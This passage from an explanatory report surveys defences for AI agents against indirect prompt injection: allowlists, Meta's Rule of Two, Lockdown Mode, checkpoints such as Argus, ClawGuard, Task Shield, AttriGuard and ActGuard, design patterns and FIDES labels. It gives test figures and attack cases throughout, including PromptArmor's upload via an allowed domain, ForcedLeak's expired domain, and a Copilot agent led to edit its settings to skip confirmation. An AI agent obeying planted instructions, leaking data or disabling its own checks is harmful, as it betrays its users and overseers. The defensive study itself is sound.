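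Lists of permitted sites can also fail. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an account the attacker controlled on Anthropic's domain.

The trifecta also covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Suppose the company removes send_mail and open_url but adds an edit_files tool. A stranger's email could then make the assistant change the bank details in the supplier's payment record. No data would leave the company, but the next payment would go to the wrong account.

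### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers sabotage too. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, meaning alter something outside the conversation, or communicate externally.

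The form comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. As Willison (2025) describes it, Chromium's programmers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta works through each pairing for an imaginary email agent. The table does the same for the office assistant.

| Properties kept | Change to the assistant | Result of the stranger's email | Cost to the manager |
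| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and C | It reads mail only from approved senders | The model never sees the email | The summary leaves out anyone not on the list |
| A and C | It has no access to the real inbox or company files | The assistant has no contract to send | It can't do the job |
| A and B | It can send only to approved recipients, or after the manager approves the draft, and open_url is off | The software refuses to send the contract to the unknown address | Replies to new contacts take longer |

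Keeping A and B suits the office assistant best. The supplier's address would be on the approved list, so the assistant could still confirm Thursday. But the supplier shouldn't see every document, and if its email asks for the manager's price ceiling, the assistant could send the figure because the address is approved. Keeping B and C has a similar weakness, because an attacker who breaks into the supplier's mailbox could write to the assistant as an approved sender.

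An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the internet is still in the prompt. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then relabelled the pairings "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is reasonable, but it requires designers to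 define B broadly. A company's public social media account contains little private data, but it would have to count as sensitive because false posts could do real damage.

Keeping A and B also doesn't stop the supplier from using hidden text to make the assistant misreport the payment terms. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's response, the agent's own mistakes, or excessive privileges. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

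### Dropping to the writer's privileges

Under a rule that David C took from Willison and Bista, an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule does not require anyone to classify tools. It resembles Hardy's remedy for the compiler, which tied each request to the customer's own rights.

For the office assistant, the rule takes effect with the supplier's first message. The supplier can't search the company's files or send mail from the manager's account, so from then on the assistant can't either. When the stranger's message enters the prompt, the assistant may do only what both writers could do, which is almost nothing beyond reporting back to the manager. This protects the contract, and also the payment record, which neither writer has the right to edit.

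This also blocks the Thursday confirmation, but the manager can get around that by splitting the work between two sessions. The first reads the mail and reports that the supplier proposed ten o'clock. The manager then opens the second and types an instruction to confirm that time. The second session has read no outside text, so it can send the message with the manager's privileges. If the supplier lied about the time, the worst result is a meeting at the wrong hour.

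The rule is hardest to apply when it isn't clear who wrote something. A colleague may forward a stranger's email or paste a supplier's wording into a shared document. If the software checks only the sender or the file's owner, it will give the outsider's text the same privileges as text the colleague wrote.

### Tasks that need all three

Splitting the work is easy when a person only has to pass on a meeting time, but many tasks are harder to divide. McKerchar argues that the agents people want must read private data, understand outside material and take action, which gives them all three parts of the trifecta. He calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness" and notes that pilot projects fail when restrictions make agents ineffective.

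This is a serious objection to any rule that only bans combinations of powers, but an operator can also narrow each power. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders has all three elements of the trifecta, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up private records and sends replies. The operator can let it open only the records of the customer who is writing and reply only to that customer's registered address. If the company has identified the customer correctly, someone who writes a malicious message can obtain only information they were already entitled to see. The privilege-drop rule works well here because the agent needs only the customer's own access rights to do the task.

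The office assistant is harder to restrict in this way because its job is to use the manager's rights in response to other people's mail. Its operator has to choose between losing some functions, asking the manager to approve some actions, and accepting a known risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by how many attacks they prevent, how often they block legitimate actions, and how much work and delay they cause. OpenAI warns that controls that make ordinary work difficult can push staff towards tools with less oversight.

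### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that removes many of the ways data could leave a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI intended it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

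An organisation's administrators assign the mode to staff through a role. Other eligible users can turn it on in their security settings, and can turn it off again for a single chat. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists these restrictions:

| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
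| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, though users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research, for longer investigations | Off |
| Agent mode, for carrying out tasks | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't give the code it generates access to the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but can work on files the user uploads |

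In this mode, ChatGPT browses stored pages and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the owner of a malicious site never receives a web address containing private data. OpenAI turns features off entirely where it can't provide strong guarantees of this kind. Willison approves of the design because fixed rules enforce it, rather than an AI system whose judgement an attacker could influence. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief. Willison (2026) quotes Stuckey's view that the mode isn't for everyone, but that people at higher risk should find it worth losing some functions.

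Connected apps, such as mail and file storage, are more complicated. On personal and self-managed Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change things in them, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces run by an organisation, it does not automatically disable every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them using two levels of risk:

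- High risk covers any use of an untrusted app. It also covers write actions in a trusted app when the administrator can't be sure that an attacker won't see the result. OpenAI recommends against allowing these.
- Medium risk covers reading from trusted apps, searching an index that administrators manage, and write actions whose results only trusted people can see. OpenAI advises caution with all of them.

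OpenAI does not class any app as low risk. Reading from a trusted app doesn't change anything in it, but can bring private data into the conversation, where an attacker could steal it by another route. By this standard, an unrestricted send_mail tool would be high risk, while adding a note to a calendar that only the manager's team can see would be medium risk.

At the same time, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. One appears on the setting that gives Codex internet access, with an explanation of what changes, what the risks are and when access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. The labels do not restrict the features, and Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access.

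Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model. OpenAI warns that hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode also doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, because risks remain from apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point's researchers had found one such gap, a way around the mode through ChatGPT's previews of web page code. OpenAI has since closed it.

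## Checking each action before it runs

Removing tools can't fully protect the office assistant, because it needs send_mail to confirm Thursday's meeting and could use the same tool to send the contract to a stranger. An operator can keep the tool and add a checkpoint, which is software that inspects each tool call after the model writes it and before it runs.

The checkpoint receives the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. It may also receive the user's request and a record of earlier calls. It can allow the call, deny it, change it (such as by removing a password from the body) or refer it to a person. After a denial, the software usually returns an error message to the model, which can continue with the rest of the task.

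The checkpoint has to be outside the model, because a model may not follow a rule that exists only in its instructions. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on GPT-5.1 in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. With no defence, 97.3% of their attacks succeeded. Putting markers around tool output and telling the model not to trust it left that figure unchanged. Telling the model to ignore any commands in tool output reduced it to 96.4%.

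Ordinary code can compare a recipient with a list only if the recipient is in its own field. O'Reilly's article therefore recommends that any action with serious consequences reach the checkpoint as a structured tool call. If an agent instead wrote "please approve the Acme invoice," another language model would have to interpret the request, and that model could make mistakes too. An agent may still take an amount from an email, but the checkpoint should compare it with the company's own records before any payment.

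### A policy for the office assistant

Here is a short policy for the manager's request, written as pseudocode:

```
# Set before the assistant opens any mail
allowed_tools      = read_mail, search_files, send_mail
allowed_folder     = the supplier contract folder
allowed_recipients = the supplier's address in company records
max_body_length    = 500 characters

check(call):
    if call.tool is not in allowed_tools:
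        return DENY
    if call.tool is search_files:
        if call.folder is not allowed_folder:
            return DENY
    if call.tool is send_mail:
        if any To, Cc or Bcc address is not in allowed_recipients:
            return DENY
        if there is an attachment or the body is over max_body_length:
            return ASK
        if the body contains an image:
            return CHANGE, with the image removed
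    return ALLOW
```

The assistant writes a one-line email confirming ten o'clock on Thursday. The checkpoint allows it because the tool is on the list, the address matches the supplier's, and the message is short and has no attachment or image.

In the attack, the assistant searches for the contract, and the checkpoint allows this because the contract is in the permitted folder. The assistant then calls send_mail with the stranger's address and the contract in the body. The address is not on the list, so the checkpoint denies the call, however reasonable the stranger's email sounded. An operator whose staff often write to new contacts could make that line return ASK instead, so that the manager decides.

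The supplier's address has to come from company records. If the assistant could add addresses it found in the inbox, a stranger could write in claiming that the supplier had changed its address.

### Where to put the checkpoint

The operator can put the checkpoint in the agent's own software, in the server that runs a tool, or in the operating system's kernel. Programs go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

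| Place | What the checkpoint can see | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent software | The user's request, the earlier calls and the full tool call | An agent that can edit its own settings may switch the check off |
| Tool server | The full tool call and the account it uses | It may not know what the user asked for |
| Kernel | Files, programs and connections used by anything the agent starts | It sees low-level operations, whose purpose can be hard to work out |

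Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode that shows the weakness of relying on the agent's own software for checks. Instructions in a file or issue report could make the agent edit a settings file so that it no longer asked for confirmation before running commands. The agent would then run the attacker's command. A check in the kernel would still have applied, because the agent could not turn it off by editing its own settings.

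If the check runs on a tool server that holds the only credential for the mail account, an agent can't bypass it by contacting the mail system directly. The same check also covers every agent that uses the server. To apply task-specific rules, though, the server needs a trustworthy copy of the user's request.

Argus, a kernel-level system built by Kashyap and colleagues, captures the user's request and works out which files and network destinations the task needs. It then holds any operation that could affect something outside the task, such as sending data or deleting an existing file, until it decides whether to allow it. It uses fixed rules for the clear cases and a small language model for the rest. If Argus rejects an operation, it stops only the process responsible, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. After ten such interventions, it ends the session.

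Researchers tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which agents ran real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Tasks completed without Argus | Tasks completed with Argus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
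| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

Argus barely reduced the number of tasks agents completed and took about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, but many attacks still succeeded. It worked best against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials. When the planted text was in a web page, a local file or search results, between 53% and 80% of attacks still succeeded on every model except Opus 4.7. Those attacks used the same kinds of file reads and web requests as ordinary work.

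The office assistant's main check, on send_mail, belongs in the mail tool's server, where the recipient is visible. A kernel check would detect the connection to the company's mail server but not the recipient, so it couldn't distinguish the meeting confirmation from the stolen contract. Kernel checks are more useful for an agent that runs code on the user's computer.

### Rules drafted for each task

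Someone has to write a policy like the office assistant's, and a new request may need a new one. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this drafting for agents built on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. Before the agent opens any outside content, the model reads the user's request and lists the websites, folders and commands the task needs. The user can edit this list before confirming it. The operator's own rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, override anything the user confirms.

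Ordinary code then checks each call against these rules. It picks out the tool or command, any file path and any network destination, and gives each one a verdict: deny if it is on a blocked list, allow if it is on a permitted list, and ask the user if it is on neither. The strictest verdict applies to the whole call, so ClawGuard asks the user about a call that combines a permitted tool with an unlisted destination. It also refers disguised commands to the user and removes recognisable secrets, such as access keys, from a call's arguments.

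Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used three sets of fixed attacks from existing benchmarks, hidden in web pages and documents. Without ClawGuard, the highest attack success rate was 6.2%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attempt. With ClawGuard, no rate was above 1%.

Attacks worked much better when the text was in a tool's description or in a skill, a file of reusable instructions and scripts that an agent loads. ClawGuard reduced the average success rate of the skill attacks across the five models from 34.3% to 8.3%. The researchers automatically refused every call that ClawGuard would have referred to a user, so this result doesn't depend on users making good decisions.

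Refusing all those calls makes an agent less useful. Zhao and colleagues measured this on web, operating-system and coding tasks with no attack under way. Under the strict setting, agents kept 87.4% of their original success rate on average, and 78.5% on the web tasks. When a user could approve up to three calls per task, the average rose to 95.1%. ClawGuard used about 5% more tokens.

The code applies the rules reliably, but a language model drafts them. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its original success rate under the strict setting, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models draft more precise rules. A user who confirms an overly broad list without reading it closely would also weaken the protection.

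### A second model as judge

The steps needed for an open-ended request may be impossible to list in advance, but a judge model can compare each tool call with the user's request as the agent works. Google's Chrome browser uses a model to review its agent's actions, and *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier research system.

Task Shield uses a language model to turn the user's message into a list of tasks. It then extracts the instructions from each tool result and from each step the agent proposes. The judge gives every instruction a score from 0 to 1 for how much it helps with each of the user's tasks. For an instruction e and tasks t₁ to tₙ, the total score is:

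C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

If the total for a tool call is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent what the user wanted. Intermediate steps can still pass. When a user wants to book a meeting room, for example, checking which rooms are free scores highly even though it books nothing. In the office assistant's case, sending the contract to an unknown address helps with neither the summary nor the meeting, so it should score zero.

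Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on the AgentDojo benchmark. With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, it cut the attack success rate from 47.69% to 2.07% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 27.19% to 2.23%. Task Shield needs extra model calls throughout a task, and Jia and colleagues write that the cost of these calls limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

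Those models are now old. Zhao and colleagues retested Task Shield on their five newer models, hiding attacks in skills and in tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. The table gives the average attack success rate across the five.

| Test | No defence | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillInject (skill files) | 34.3% | 24.8% | 8.3% |
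| MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 37.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench (MCP tools) | 23.4% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

Zhao and colleagues had to adapt Task Shield to OpenClaw themselves and were comparing it with their own system, which may explain part of the gap. The difference could also plausibly be real, because a poisoned tool description can present a harmful step as a normal part of using the tool, giving the judge grounds to think the step serves the task. The description has no effect on a rule that permits only certain destinations.

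Outside text can mislead the judge as well as the agent, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to fool it may work.

### Running the agent again with weaker outside text

Asking a model to explain its next action is a weak check, because a deceived model can give a convincing reason. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what caused a tool call by rerunning the agent's latest step with the outside text weakened and checking whether the agent still proposes the same call.

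1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the outside content to keep its facts but make it less like an instruction. It turns structured data into plain sentences and changes direct requests into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement about what the text recommends. A stronger setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
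3. The agent chooses its next step again, using the rewritten content. Its earlier actions stay the same so that the two runs don't drift apart.
4. If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard lets it through. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The stranger's request would become a report that somebody wants a copy of the contract. The office assistant would probably mention this in its summary and not propose sending anything. It should still be able to confirm the meeting, because the manager asked for that and the rewritten mail still contains the time.

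He and colleagues define the quantity they are trying to detect as the control effect. Let p be the probability that the agent makes a call after reading the original content, and p₀ the probability once the content can inform the agent but no longer direct it. Then:

control effect = log p − log p₀

Suppose the assistant would send the contract 80% of the time after reading the original email, but only 1% of the time if the email had no power to direct it. The control effect is log(80%/1%), or about 4.4. If the figures for the meeting confirmation were 95% and 90%, its control effect would be about 0.05. Commercial models often don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears.

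The main test used 882 attack cases from AgentDojo and four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks to 0%. When there was no attack, Gemini's task completion rate rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with AttriGuard, while Llama's fell from 59.78% to 54.35%. The extra runs roughly tripled the time per task, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds for Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds for Llama.

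He and colleagues also built an adaptive attacker, gave it information about how AttriGuard worked, and allowed it up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no more successes with Gemini. The same attacker succeeded in 18 of the Gemini cases against a defence in which a model deletes suspected instructions from outside text, although standard attacks had never worked against that defence.

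Long tasks cause false alarms because every legitimate call must pass its own second run. Llama's success on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls, fell by roughly 20% even without an attack. He and colleagues suggest asking the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it.

### Tracing a call to the text behind it

AttriGuard can show that outside text probably caused a call, but not which passage was responsible. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find that passage and hide it, so that the agent can use the rest of the document.

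Each time the agent writes a call, it also predicts one to three tools that it may need next. If the next call uses a tool outside that prediction, ActGuard finds the five passages of outside text most relevant to the call and tests the effect of hiding each one. A small model estimates how likely the agent was to choose the unexpected tool, f, and the most plausible predicted tool, g. The advantage of f over g is:

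A = log P(f) / |f| − log P(g) / |g|

Here |f| and |g| are the numbers of tokens in the tools' names, so a long name doesn't count against a tool. The score for a passage s is the change in this advantage when ActGuard hides it:

Δ(s) = A with s − A without s

A positive score means that the passage made the agent more likely to call the unexpected tool. A verifier model then reads the suspicious passages alongside the user's request. If it confirms an injection, ActGuard hides the passage and the agent writes its tool call again.

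An attack can use a tool that the agent was already expected to call. The office assistant could well call send_mail after reading the mail, with or without an attack. When the agent predicted the tool, ActGuard searches the outside text for the call's arguments instead. Here, it would find the unknown address in the stranger's email. In one group of tests, removing this search raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5%.

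Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, and it includes some outside instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

| Model | Attack success without ActGuard | Attack success with ActGuard | Tasks completed under attack without ActGuard | Tasks completed under attack with ActGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
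| GPT-4o-mini | 51.07% | 2.14% | 35.36% | 47.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.11% | 2.32% | 7.68% | 26.07% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% | 0.00% | 67.68% | 57.50% |

The older models benefited most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already resisted most of the attacks. ActGuard stopped the rest, but the share of tasks the model completed fell by about ten percentage points. The model's success rate without attacks also fell, from 70% to 60%. ActGuard increased token use by about a quarter and roughly doubled the time per task, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds.

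### Steps that are harmless one at a time

If the supplier asked for the manager's price ceiling, the office assistant's policy would not stop the assistant from disclosing it. The assistant could find the figure in the contract folder and send it to the supplier in one short line, because the policy allows both calls.

The operator could add a rule that returns ASK whenever send_mail follows search_files. That would catch this attack, but it would also interrupt the manager whenever an ordinary reply came after a search. A more precise rule would require information about where the figure came from and who may see it.

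Spending limits have a similar gap. The sample policy in O'Reilly's article rejects any invoice above $50,000 and requires a person to approve any above $10,000. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could submit six invoices for $9,000 each and collect $54,000 without anyone's approval. As with refunds, the checkpoint needs a running total as well as a limit on each payment.

Argus tracks some combinations of this kind, such as an agent reading a password file, packing it into an archive and uploading the archive to a permitted site. Argus marks any process that reads a sensitive file, along with the files and processes that receive data from it. The general list of permitted sites doesn't apply to a marked process, so the upload needs a separate judgement unless the user's request named the destination.

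### What a judge can't see

Some attacks that got past these systems looked like part of the agent's task. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The adaptive attacker reduced its text to a hint that more information was available there, and the agent opened the site as part of ordinary research. AttriGuard's weakening of the text made no difference because the text contained hardly any instruction to weaken.

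ClawGuard had a similar problem with skills that changed how the agent did its work. One told the agent to skip its review of environmentally friendly websites and give them high scores. Another told it to delete paragraphs containing words such as "climate" and presented this as a company communications policy. The agent could follow both instructions without using a forbidden tool, file or destination.

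A judge can be missing the same context that a classifier scanning incoming mail is missing. If the stranger claims to be the supplier's lawyer, the manager's request and the proposed call don't show whether that is true. Company records might settle it. If they don't, the manager has to decide.

Judges also block legitimate work when they lack context. Argus raised an alarm in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2, mostly in tasks where the agent found its destinations as it worked. In those tasks, an address the user never mentioned may be the next step in the research or may belong to an attacker.

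### Lists that go out of date

A fixed list avoids many of these judgements, but somebody has to maintain it. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce relied on a trusted domain that had expired, which researchers at Noma bought for about five dollars. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the domain was on a list in Salesforce's Content Security Policy, which limits where a page can load material from. The planted text could make the agent put customers' email addresses into an image link pointing to the researchers' server.

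The destination check worked as designed, confirming that the domain's name was on the list. But Salesforce had meant to trust the domain's owner, and the owner had changed. SecurityWeek reports that a real attack would have had a good chance of going unnoticed because the domain was trusted.

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce introduced new controls on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began blocking agents from sending output to any web address outside a trusted list. This prevents output from reaching unlisted sites, but the protection depends on keeping the list accurate.

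Operators can reduce this risk by giving each entry an expiry date and checking who owns the domain before renewing the entry. The office assistant's list of recipients needs the same care. If the supplier closed down and someone else bought its domain, the address in the company's records would still pass the check, and the new owner would receive the manager's mail.

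## Keeping outside text from steering the action

A checkpoint reviews a tool call after the model has read the outside text and may already have followed instructions in it. Other designs intervene earlier, so that a stranger's email can supply a value, such as a meeting time, but can't determine which tools run or where anything is sent.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle behind these designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do.

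### A plan made before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes its list of tool calls while the prompt contains only trusted text. Ordinary software then holds the agent to that list. For the purchasing manager's request, the plan could be:

1. Read today's mail about the supplier contract.
2. Write a summary for the manager.
3. Find the proposed meeting time in the supplier's message.
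4. Send a confirmation of that time to the supplier's address in company records.

The stranger's email, which contains a request for the contract, enters at step 1. The plan has no step that searches for the contract or writes to the stranger, so the request can affect only the summary.

Outside text can still supply details that the plan leaves open. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan fixes the calendar, the email tool and the boss's address, but anyone who can add a calendar entry can change the email's contents. If the agent has to look up the address in the user's email, outside text can determine the recipient too.

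The plan also has to anticipate every step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this limits an email assistant only slightly, because untrusted text should seldom decide what such an assistant does. The manager's request can be planned this way, but nobody could list the steps for "Sort out whatever the supplier needs" before opening the supplier's email.

### A separate model for reading

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Its answers go into variables, and the privileged model sees only their names. The privileged model might write this for the meeting:

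```
mail = read_mail(today, from = supplier)
time = quarantined_model("What time does this propose?", mail)
send_mail(to = supplier's address in company records, body = time)
```

The privileged model never learns what `time` contains. Ordinary software inserts the value when it runs send_mail.

An attacker can still fool the quarantined model. It might return the wrong time or, if it can write a whole reply, a message that misleads its recipient. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that such a reply could also carry private data in invisible characters, or a new injection aimed at a colleague's assistant.

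Malicious text can do less damage when the quarantined model can give only a short answer in a fixed format. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be included in the email, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This is the map-reduce pattern, one of the six listed in the table below.

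| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that the designers did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Steps that depend on what the text says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Tasks that don't divide by document |
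| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles only variable names | The planner's ability to react to the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps that the program does not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that draw on the user's own wording |

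Context minimisation mainly protects against manipulation by the user. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount can influence the search for offers, but the system removes the customer's words from the context before the model writes the quote.

### Extraction into fixed fields

An agent that needs an email address may call a tool that also returns a postal address, a description and comments, any of which could contain an injection. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model state in advance what data it expects from a tool, in what format and within what limits. For example, a date might have to follow a year-month-day pattern, and an age to fall between 0 and 120. A model then extracts only that data from the result, and the rest never reaches the agent.

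Combined with a second check, this kept the average attack success rate below 1% on AgentDojo with each of three models. At most about 1 attack succeeded for every 100 tasks completed, compared with 3 to 6 for the safest of the older defences tested. The test used standard attacks, and a language model did the extraction, so an attacker who studied the system might fool the model. Ordinary code could check a date more reliably than the model.

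Fixed fields don't help with a summary, which needs the whole email. For long text, Yu and colleagues use their second check, in which they show the text to a model and see whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, they reject the text or have the model remove the words responsible. An email that only makes the assistant report the wrong payment terms would pass, because it triggers no tool call.

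### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and ordinary code uses the labels to decide whether a tool call may run. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, give each piece of data two labels:

- Its integrity is either trusted or untrusted. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs was.
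- Its confidentiality is the set of people who may read it. A person may read a result only if they may read all of its inputs.

Write R(x) for the permitted readers of x. If the software produces z from x and y, then:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read x, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read y, only Ben and Chloe may read z.

For an email with body x and recipient r, send_mail(x, r) runs only if both of these conditions hold:

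1. r is in R(x).
2. Trusted data chose both the action and r.

The body may be untrusted. The reader condition alone would limit the harm from an injection, because nobody could receive data they weren't entitled to see, but it would not stop the injection. The trust condition alone would stop a stranger from choosing the action, but the manager could still deliberately send a document to someone not on its list of readers.

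The office assistant produced two emails in the attack, the meeting confirmation and the message containing the contract. Suppose only the sender and recipient may read an incoming email, and only the manager, the legal department and the supplier may read the contract.

| | Meeting confirmation | Message with the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the body, x | The supplier's email | The contract file |
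| Permitted readers, R(x) | Manager, supplier | Manager, legal department, supplier |
| Recipient, r | Supplier | Stranger |
| Is r in R(x)? | Yes | No |
| What chose the action | The manager's request (trusted) | The stranger's email (untrusted) |
| What chose r | Company records (trusted) | The stranger's email (untrusted) |
| Decision | Run | Block |

Labels also keep the price ceiling from the supplier, which could have obtained it under the checkpoint's short policy. The supplier is an approved recipient but not a permitted reader of that figure, so the code blocks the message.

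In the left-hand column, the manager's request can count as the source of the action only if the model that wrote the call had not read the mail. In an ordinary agent loop, both incoming emails are already in the prompt when the model writes the call, so anything it writes could depend on either of them. The whole prompt is therefore untrusted, and its permitted readers are {manager, supplier} ∩ {manager, stranger}, which leaves only the manager. The code would block every later email to the supplier, including the confirmation. To be useful, labels need the kind of separation that the dual LLM pattern provides.

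### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built that combination into a system called FIDES. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the prompt's, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner still sees everything else. For instance, a mail server can verify a sender's address, so the planner could see who wrote each message without seeing the body.

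Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. A user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES handles this in steps:

1. The agent reads the emails, and their contents go into a variable.
2. A model without tools answers whether any of them requests a meeting. The software forces the answer to be yes or no.
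3. The planner looks at that answer.
4. If it is yes, the model without tools extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Strictly speaking, the planner has now seen untrusted data, but a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can accept it. An attacker could still cause an unwanted event or prevent a real one.

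On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its label rules switched off still let 21 through, because the planner could open the variables and continue as normal. With the rules on, none succeeded. The rules reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no label rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
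| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the loss in three of the four settings. It did worse on travel, where the rules rarely blocked anything but GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel figure to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

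The perfect security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, and an attack could get through any field the company wrongly marks as trusted.

### ROPE

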